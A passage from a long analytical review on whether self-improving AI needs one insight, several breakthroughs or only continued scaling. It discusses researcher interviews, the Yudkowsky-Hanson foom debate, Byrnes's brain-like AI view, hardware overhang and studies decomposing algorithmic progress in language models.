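Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be the harder part. According to Field, some said AI needed a breakthrough in memory, creativity, taste or the ability to produce genuinely new ideas, while others thought it needed one in telling true hypotheses from false ones.

AI has since supplied much of the creativity, at least in mathematics. The 9/4 theorem on matrix multiplication is one example, and Genewein and colleagues list others, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and another about the limits of quantum computers. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a mathematician or a computer program can check a proof as soon as it is written.

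Research judgment, often called taste, means knowing which ideas are worth trying before anyone has tried them. Two participants thought this was the real difficulty behind creativity, since an AI can easily produce thousands of ideas but has to find the few good ones. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre, a small minority matter enormously, and experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. He also thought models tend to learn what is typical in their training data rather than what is exceptional. Nothing as clear as a proof has yet shown that AI has good research judgment, partly because it can take years to find out whether a judgment was right.

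The participants who mentioned memory raised a concern similar to one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in June 2025 that AI systems mainly lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A new employee gets better over several months by noticing mistakes, but a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it repeats a mistake unless someone reminds it. Developers have partly worked around this by letting models write notes and reread them later. Notes work well for facts, such as where a team keeps its data, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

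Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, emphasized sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, and said in November 2025 that AI models generalize far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while a language model trains on thousands of times more words than a person hears or reads by adulthood. That gap remains, but AI may not need to close it if it can generate practice problems in large numbers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could overcome a shortage of good data by training on their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

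When the interviews took place, models had already gained at least one of the abilities thought necessary for self-improvement. A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that self-improvement has a threshold, which depends partly on whether a model can rank its own answers from best to worst. He said that models could not do this until relatively recently.

Together, these answers name about five missing breakthroughs, but Field does not report that any one researcher named all of them. One person said memory, for example, and another said taste. Some of the answers may also describe the same ability, because someone with good taste in hypotheses is good at guessing which ones are true. The interviews are therefore better evidence that AI still lacks something important than that it lacks several separate things.

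### Thorstad on the cost of new ideas

Thorstad reaches a skeptical conclusion without naming any missing ability. He starts with how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 percent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a model by Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such unusual growth is implausible from the start.

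He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the remaining fish are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew more slowly. The progress chipmakers got from a given research effort fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

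Stricter safety rules explain some of the decline in drugs, but the overall pattern is well documented. Even so, the computing power of chips kept doubling throughout those 43 years because the industry put ever more people and money into research. In a takeoff, the number of researchers would grow even faster, since companies could run as many copies of an AI researcher as their chips allowed. Harder ideas would slow a takeoff, but whether they would stop it depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the research effort.

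Thorstad's argument applies even if AI progress comes from thousands of small improvements, so it does not show that several breakthroughs are needed. But he does give a reason to expect that, if several are needed, later ones would be harder to find than earlier ones.

### How long four breakthroughs would take

A simple calculation shows how much the number of breakthroughs matters. Suppose that AI needs four breakthroughs. For each one, researchers are equally likely to succeed in any month, and the average wait is five years. They might have to find the breakthroughs in sequence, because each depends on the one before, or they might be able to look for all four at once.

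| What AI needs | Average wait | Found within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 5 years | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| Four in sequence | 20 years | 2% | 14% | 57% |
| Four in parallel | 10.4 years | 16% | 56% | 93% |

Finding the four breakthroughs one after another, at an average of five years each, takes an average of 20 years. Searching for all four at once reduces the average to 10.4 years. Any of the four could come first, so the first arrives after an average of 5/4 years. The second takes another 5/3 years, the third 5/2, and the last 5. The total is longer than five years because self-improving AI needs all four, including the slowest.

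The parallel case assumes there are enough people to work on every problem at full strength. If a fixed group of researchers divides its time equally among the unsolved problems, and its progress on each is proportional to the time spent, the average wait goes back up to 20 years. If a single idea supplies all four abilities, the average wait is five years.

Later breakthroughs could also be harder or easier than earlier ones. If each takes twice as long as the one before, as an extreme version of Thorstad's argument might suggest, the average wait is 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 75 years. If each takes half as long, because better AI helps with the search, the average wait is a little over nine years. AI needs the same four abilities in all of these cases, but the average wait ranges from 5 to 75 years.

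The claim that four breakthroughs would take four times as long as one therefore depends mainly on the assumption that researchers must find them one after another, each no easier than the last. The abilities on current lists do not obviously meet that condition, since different teams can work on memory and research judgment at the same time. But researchers may not notice some gaps until they have closed others. For example, physicists had to learn that uranium nuclei split before they could measure how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases.

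Even four breakthroughs in sequence have a 2 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 14 percent chance within ten. Someone confident that AI needs four hard discoveries can reasonably bet against a takeoff this decade, but cannot rule one out in decisions where a 2 percent risk matters.

### Lists that scaling overtook

Researchers have long listed what AI lacks, and many of the entries are now out of date. Michael Dyer, an AI professor, told Kruel that machines first had to understand language. He said Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not read a child's story and explain why the characters did what they did. John Tromp, a computer scientist known for his work on the game of Go, expected computers to be good only at well-defined, specialized tasks for the rest of his life. Today's chatbots explain stories easily, and the same system can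 also write software and translate Japanese.

Russell's list has also become shorter. Language models acquired much of the common sense that he thought was missing, AI agents now plan long tasks in large steps, and newer models try one line of reasoning and abandon it for another. A former researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that people in the companies remember the objections of two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". The objections about memory and taste could also turn out to be false.

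Part of the reply is that scaling did not produce this progress alone. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new idea in 2017, and some of the methods used to train models to reason were also new ideas. Skeptics may have been right that AI needed breakthroughs but wrong about how long those would take.

Even if scaling has a good record, it may not supply every ability that self-improving AI needs. Suppose that four abilities are missing and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of appearing as companies scale up their models. The chance that all four appear is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 percent. The chance that exactly one fails to appear is also 41 percent, and the chance that two or more fail to appear is 18 percent. Even someone who expects scaling to supply each ability should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one will still be missing.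 But this also counts against the view that several breakthroughs are needed, because one remaining gap is much more likely than several.

The abilities that AI gained from scaling may also have been the easiest to gain that way. Models could learn language from the trillions of words people had already written, and computers can check millions of practice answers in mathematics and programming. Field points out that paradigm-shifting ideas, by contrast, are rare, so models have few examples to learn from, and that no one can yet check which of today's hypotheses will turn out to matter.

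AI research is easier to test than some technologies, however, because an AI can often find out within hours whether a new training method improves a small model. It is harder to judge whether the improvement will carry over to a very large model, where a single test can cost millions of dollars. One milestone that participants suggested to Field and colleagues addresses this problem by requiring an AI to propose a new approach to the later stages of training, then show that it works on a model with about 30 billion adjustable values.

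Another participant, a researcher at a large technology company, proposed testing models' judgment in isolation. Researchers would ask models to evaluate new ideas in a field whose papers were not in their training data. If the scores kept rising from one generation to the next, he said, he might agree that an intelligence explosion was getting closer.

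## The case that one insight, or none, would be enough

People who doubt that self-improving AI needs several hard breakthroughs disagree about what it does need. Some think that AI lacks one important idea, and that finding it would set off a very fast takeoff. Others think that AI companies already have the methods they need and will automate AI research by scaling them up. If language models stopped improving tomorrow, this second group would be proved wrong, but people waiting for one insight would have little reason to change their minds.

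### Yudkowsky's threshold

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could suddenly race ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts. "Foom" is their word for an explosively fast takeoff. Hanson doubted that a small team could manage one, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described several ways steady effort can produce a sudden jump.

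In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one easier to reach. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. It also produced surpluses and cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. Invention could therefore speed up without inventors trying any harder.

Even if AI needs several discoveries, the wait could be shorter if each discovery speeds up the next. Four discoveries made in sequence take 20 years if they average five years each. But if the first takes five years and each later one takes a tenth as long as the one before, all four take about five and a half years.

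A cycle is a process whose output feeds back into it, like the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. In his first self-sustaining reaction, k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced, was only 1.0006. At 0.9994, each starting neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in total before its chain died out. At 1.0006, the number keeps growing until someone stops the reaction. The pile therefore behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56.

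An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes many kinds of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers. They collect so many special cases that they never gain anything by evolving general addition. A person who understands addition can do all of these sums without learning each case separately.

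Yudkowsky's next post added recursion, in which a system improves the thing that does the improving. Most programs that seem to do this gain little from it. An optimizing compiler, for example, rewrites other programs to run faster. If it rewrites itself, it does the same job faster but no better. Yudkowsky calculated that, even on generous assumptions, a first gain of 20 percent would grow to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never pass 25 percent.

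EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer. It worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion at a war game without having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer new ones, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked insight, even though it had recursion.

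He therefore expected a jump when an AI becomes able to do AI theory, which means understanding why a method works well enough to devise a better one. Until then, people have to supply the ideas. One missing ability could keep k below one even if the AI had everything else, and adding it could push k above one. This could happen even if that last ability were no harder to discover than the earlier ones.

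This explains how a single insight could trigger a takeoff, but it does not show that one will. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a self-improving AI is only loosely like a uranium pile, because it cannot make the same improvement to the same code twice.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky drew his evidence that such thresholds exist from biology. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and he puts the genetic overlap between the two species at 95 percent. Natural selection makes small changes one after another, so it had time to make only a limited number. Yet only humans build anything like a nuclear power plant. He infers that a small change to the design of a mind can enormously increase what it achieves, and that AI researchers might come across one.

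Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase gave a species control of the planet. Companies might likewise enlarge their models a hundredfold several times with modest results, then do it once more and change the world. Alexander also suggests that if 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the decades since AI research began in the 1950s, the seven million years from chimpanzees to humans correspond to about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and it is hard to see why evolution and AI research should run in proportion.

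Paul Christiano, who pictures a takeoff as a much faster Industrial Revolution, replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which takes little science or technology. Simple changes that would have made them much better at science could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI companies select directly for usefulness, so they should take each easy improvement as soon as it is available. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally opens one, but a company that aims for profit would have done so sooner.

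Christiano still expects enormous changes. He predicts that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Yudkowsky answered that humans did not evolve to do nuclear engineering either. Natural selection favored brains that could chip flint and outwit rivals, and the same brains could also design reactors. He thinks this shows that some designs master a huge range of subjects at once, and that AI could reach one suddenly. Christiano persuaded Alexander that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight.

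That seems right, though Christiano's reply doesn't rule out an improvement that nobody has thought of. Evolution may have missed an improvement because it was selecting for something else. AI companies now train models specifically to write code and do research, so somebody has probably tried any small and obvious change that would make the models ten times better. But a company can test only the changes its researchers think of.

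The human case was also less sudden than it looks. People with modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a reactor, and they needed that time to accumulate knowledge and pass it on. A language model starts with much of that knowledge because it trains on human writing, so if it acquired a missing ability, it could use it immediately. But it may already have gained much of the benefit of human culture, which would leave less room for a jump.

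### Byrnes's missing core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, however much companies scale them. He expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm that today's AI lacks, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and guesses that this will lead to human-level AI in about 5 to 25 years.

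Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the human brain. Its roughly 100 million units have a similar layered structure, which suggests to him that one general learning method accounts for most of what the cortex does. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into the human genome, which is fairly small. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

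Byrnes thinks little else would stand in the way once the missing insight was found. A single gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level AI. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, and 15 people could do 30 person-years in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects this step to take two years at most, and possibly less than a week if a single training run reaches superintelligence.

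He attributes the difference to how the systems learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A system that had to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive for a long time, and by the time it could compete with language models, it would have solved most of the hard problems. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

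This takeoff does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be close to superintelligent, so self-improvement would only shorten a period that was short anyway. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about this, although both expect a sudden jump.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits, but he points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, but that did not show that no proof existed. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it.

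Another objection, in the spirit of Christiano, is that well before an AI reached human level, developers would use its speed and its ability to copy itself to make up for its weaknesses, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs some ingredient that is slow to supply, and that he cannot think of one for an AI that works like the brain. If developers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain does it.

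Byrnes cannot think of a bottleneck, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Language models also rest on a fairly simple idea, the transformer, yet ChatGPT came five years after its invention, and developers have kept finding improvements since. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes argues that such improvements come mostly from language models' heavy reliance on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not share. Nobody can check this claim until someone has the algorithm for such an AI.

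He wrote that language models get almost all their power from imitation, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. AI has since gone beyond that knowledge in mathematics, for example with the 9/4 theorem on matrix multiplication. This weakens his reason for expecting language models to stall, but not his argument that a better algorithm exists.

### How a delay can make a takeoff faster

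A missing insight is usually a reason to expect a slower path to superintelligence. An overhang of unused computing power can reverse part of that conclusion. Without one, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out, the first powerful AI might be very expensive and therefore stay rare. According to *AI Takeoff*, a wiki page, Yudkowsky counts overhangs among the reasons to expect a fast takeoff. The mechanism has four steps:

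1. Researchers lack the insight, so they cannot build an AI that does their job, however many chips they have.
2. Companies keep buying chips for other purposes.
3. Someone finds the insight, and by then a human-level AI researcher needs only a small share of the available chips.
4. The owners of the other chips run more copies of it, or a larger and faster version, and set them all to work on AI research.

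Suppose the largest project starts with just enough computing power to run one such AI, and its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Delay before someone finds the insight | Copies the project can run at once |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.5 |
| 3 years | 16 |
| 5 years | 98 |
| 10 years | about 9,500 |

After a five-year delay, the project has about 98 (2.5<sup>5</sup>) times as much computing power as it needs for one AI, so it can start 98 copies at once. Without the delay, it would have started with one copy and added more as it bought chips, reaching the same 98 after five years. People would have had those five years to get used to AI researchers and study their mistakes.

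Anders Sandberg described this argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), after giving a talk on it with the researcher Carl Shulman. They thought software was probably the obstacle, because computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Rare insights also do not come much faster when more people look for them, and Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 working for ten. He concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that begins gradually, and that pessimists should expect a late and very sudden one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

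The argument has become more relevant since 2010, because companies now buy enormous numbers of chips for AI. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Companies have now scaled up, so they could quickly train a very large model with any new method they believed in.

Alexander also estimates how long the wait might be, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If something has already lasted t years, the chance that it ends within another s years is roughly s / (t + s). The transformer appeared nine years ago. If nothing as important has happened since, the chance of an equally important advance is 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years.

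The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Alexander expects it sooner than the formula suggests, because the field has far more researchers than it used to. But an advance as large as the transformer might not be the one that self-improving AI needs. His estimate is a good reply to people who say AI must be many decades away because it lacks an insight, but it rests on very little data.

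### When chips are not enough

An overhang makes a takeoff faster only if the new method is limited mainly by chips. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to train, and adding chips does not shorten the training. Ten generations would then take ten years, whether a company could run one copy of its best AI or 98. Byrnes expects developers to avoid this problem by redesigning slow training so that many chips can share the work. He thinks training a brain-like AI from scratch to an adult human level would take a couple of weeks, and at that rate ten generations would take less than five months.

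Experiments can cause the same delay if each depends on the result of the last, or if they involve growing cells or testing robots. Michael Littman gave Kruel a reason of this kind. He expected human-level AI to arrive late and then improve slowly, a combination that Sandberg found hard to defend. The two expectations are consistent if experiments are the bottleneck, because unused chips would do little to speed them up.

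The new method might also need data that nobody has collected. Several companies are working on world models, AI systems that learn how the world works by observing it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the ideal training material as first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Startups pay people to record it with cameras strapped to their foreheads while they cook and do laundry, and even a hundredfold surplus of chips would not produce those recordings.

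The insight might also come in pieces. If an early version works badly but is still useful, companies will start using their chips for it while they improve it, and people will see the takeoff coming. Some of the existing chips may also be unsuitable or needed for something else. If only a tenth of the computing power in the five-year example is available, the project can start with about ten copies instead of 98.

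### The view that no new insight is needed

Many people at AI companies think that nothing essential is missing. They expect researchers to keep making small improvements, but none that opens an ability out of reach of existing methods. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models have kept getting better as companies have given them more computing power, data and training.
2. Training by trial and error makes models better at tasks whose results a computer can check.
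3. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, including writing code and measuring whether a change improves a model.
4. So existing methods will produce models that can do AI research.

In the trial-and-error training that Transformer describes, a model practices in a simulated "gym" on problems with clear answers, such as programming tasks or mathematical proofs. A computer checks each answer, and the model adjusts when it fails. This method accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, and companies can extend it by building more gyms.

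The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps, because "much of AI research" is not all of it. Models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is unclear which action deserves the reward, as is often the case when choosing a research direction. Someone who expects existing methods to be enough has to believe either that models will carry over their skills from tasks with clear answers, or that companies will find ways to check work on the remaining tasks.

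In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a skeptic complains that people who expect human-level AI soon rarely spell out such steps, and tries to do it for them. In the skeptic's version, they accept that AI may be much worse at truly novel tasks, but believe that research programs already under way will very soon create the architectures to fix that. Their view then depends on a prediction about the next few years of research as well as an extrapolation from the past.

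The view has many supporters. Byrnes, who rejects it, estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. In Field's interviews, a narrow majority of the researchers with a clear position expected scaling to be enough to automate AI research. Owen and Bye (2026) note in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers.

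According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese article on self-improvement research, OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI would have little basis for that date if it thought it was waiting for an unknown idea. However, the date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has an incentive to impress investors.

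Other leading figures are less sure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, and his new company has raised more than a billion dollars to try something else. Even OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs.

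AI already does a large part of AI research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models recently made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly because of help from AI.

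These are signs that existing methods can automate much of AI research, but not that they can automate all of it. When Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, the best agent achieved 15 percent of the published technique's benefit. Someone who believes in scaling can answer that the next models will do better, as newer models have on most other tests.

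Even if no insight is missing, a fast takeoff does not follow. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that self-improvement will not lead to a fast takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also skeptical, though the blog host's introduction says belief in a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers. *AI 2027* predicts a fast takeoff. It accepts that AI gets harder to improve as it advances, but predicts that research effort will grow faster than the difficulty once AIs supply that effort.

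Sandberg's argument suggests that a takeoff without a missing insight would start more gradually. Companies would use new chips as they arrived, so no large surplus of unused chips would build up, and people would see AI take over research one task at a time. But gradual progress can still have sudden effects. In an illustration by Alexander, an AI's IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely.

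Which view is right also affects which precautions make sense. If scaling is enough, a government can learn a great deal by watching the few companies that own very large data centers. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once people knew the missing algorithm, and most of them would not need a data center.

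## Whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones

Predictions of one decisive insight and predictions of steady scaling imply different patterns in AI's past progress. A few advances should account for most of the gains so far if large insights drive progress, but the gains should be spread over hundreds or thousands of improvements if small ones do. Researchers have looked for both patterns in the history of technology and in language models.

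### Hanson's case for many small pieces

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large packages. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that AI has followed this pattern so far. He accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

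He still expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but across the whole world at once. A single team could leave everyone else behind only if it made an unusually large advance.

Part of Hanson's evidence comes from how often scientists cite each other's papers. Fields differ in how much they cite, so researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 scores the same as one with 6 in a field that averages 2. After this adjustment, most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations. Hanson reasons that a field with larger advances should have more unequal citations. He therefore predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields, and said a clear exception could change his mind.

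However, the distribution that fields share is very unequal. It is roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve. With a spread typical of citation data, the top 1 percent of papers receive about 12 percent of all citations, and the top 10 percent receive about 44 percent. So the data suggest that advances vary in size about as much in one field as in another, not that they are all small. Citations might also reflect only a paper's rank in importance. The best paper in a field could get the most citations whether it was twice or a thousand times as important as the next one. Hanson thought this unlikely but had no direct evidence against it.

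He also argues from breadth in *How Different AGI Software*, pointing out that one invention can transform a company's product but hardly affects a nation's output, which depends on a vast number of products. Human-level AI would have to handle almost every mental task in the economy, so he expects its progress to look more like a nation's economic growth. Language models have weakened this argument, because a single kind of training now produces systems that translate, write software and prove theorems.

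Even narrow programs can improve through both large and small changes. A reader of Hanson's post described the program that beat the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The reader said it had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, together about 40 percent of the gain. A few others added 25 to 35 points each, and many added less.

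Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. That now looks far too long, though he could be wrong about the date and still be right about the size of the insights behind AI progress.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

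The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. Some of these jumps might only reflect patchy records. The team judged that ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly broke with an established trend. The first nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

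Ten is a high count because the team looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. Even so, these trends averaged only about one large, clear jump per thousand years, and such jumps accounted for 14 percent of total progress. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

How often large jumps appear also depends on the measure. Eleven of the 16 trends in a single product feature, such as building height, had a jump of over a century of progress, but none of the six trends closer to a product's purpose did. A rich enough builder can put up a record-breaking tower without making buildings much more useful. Nuclear weapons likewise made no clear jump in destructive power per dollar. For AI, a sudden leap on one test is therefore weaker evidence than a leap in how much useful work a system can do.

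Two of the cases came from AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. The AlexNet finding is weak because there were only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. But it illustrates that an idea can change a field's direction without a huge immediate jump in performance.

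These results make a sudden jump in AI look unlikely, but they may not cover the case that worries Yudkowsky. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats jumps in an existing trend separately from cases where something goes from zero to one. For instance, there was no trend in flight speed before the first airplane flew. If a missing insight gave AI an ability that no earlier system had, existing trends would be a poor guide to what happened next.

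### The dispute over AlphaGo

Yudkowsky and Hanson both tried to apply their theories to Go, a board game that computers had long played badly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It had learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It became superhuman after three days, and its design was simpler, with one neural network instead of the original AlphaGo's two.

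Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's theory, an AI company should not be able to race ahead, because it needs much accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts from other companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Go programs had also gone from having no serious chance against professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted such fast progress and would have lost money betting against it.

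Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He added that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

A huge AI advance is stronger evidence about who is right if the test was agreed beforehand than if someone picked the advance out afterwards. Suppose that 1 percent of notable AI advances are huge if Hanson is right, and 5 percent if Yudkowsky is. Among 100 advances, the chance of at least one huge one is then 63 percent if Hanson is right and 99 percent if Yudkowsky is. Picking out a huge advance afterwards therefore favors Yudkowsky by only about 1.6 to 1. If the two men had agreed beforehand to judge by the next advance, and it had turned out to be huge, the evidence would favor Yudkowsky by 5 to 1. Two in a row would favor him by 25 to 1.

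Hanson's reply is mostly right, because nobody had chosen AlphaGo Zero as the test beforehand. AlphaGo Zero was also too closely related to AlphaGo to count as an independent second case. The transformer is a better candidate for the second big advance. Researchers at Google published it four months before AlphaGo Zero, and it turned out to be useful for many tasks, while AlphaGo Zero played only Go.

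### Taking language models apart

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can train them with and without a particular idea and measure how much computing power it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power, its gain is threefold. An analysis of hundreds of models estimated that better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues then tried to find out which ideas produced that gain.

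The researchers took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from better placement of the step that keeps the numbers inside the network stable. A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer formula inside the artificial neurons gave 1.17-fold. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training made less than a 5 percent difference.

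Even these modest numbers overstate the total. Multiplying the separate results for four kinds of change predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but when the team reversed all four together, the gain was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Removing ideas one at a time can therefore make each look more important than it was.

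The team then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They also calculated the effect of a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. For the amount of computing that went into a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
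| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms. Two tenfold gains, for example, would each count as half of a hundredfold gain.

### Why some gains appear only at large scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power because the transformer improves more with each increase. Some errors in predicting text are unavoidable, since nobody can always guess the next word. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, ten times as much computing removed about 14 percent of the LSTM's avoidable error and about 19 percent of the transformer's. This small difference compounds with each tenfold increase. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance, 29 times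 at a higher one, and, by extrapolation, about 77 times with the computing budgets of 2017.

The balancing rule became more valuable for a different reason, which is that the mistake it corrected wasted more computing as companies scaled up. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule, known as Kaplan scaling, under which a developer with 100 times as much computing should train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and text should each grow roughly tenfold. The two rules give similar results for small models, so the mistake made little difference at first.

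These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values and leading models have many billions. A 25 percent change in the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement could lower the total gain to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, though its author still thinks gains of this kind are important. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the transformer was the largest contributor the team found.

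### What the 2026 estimates add

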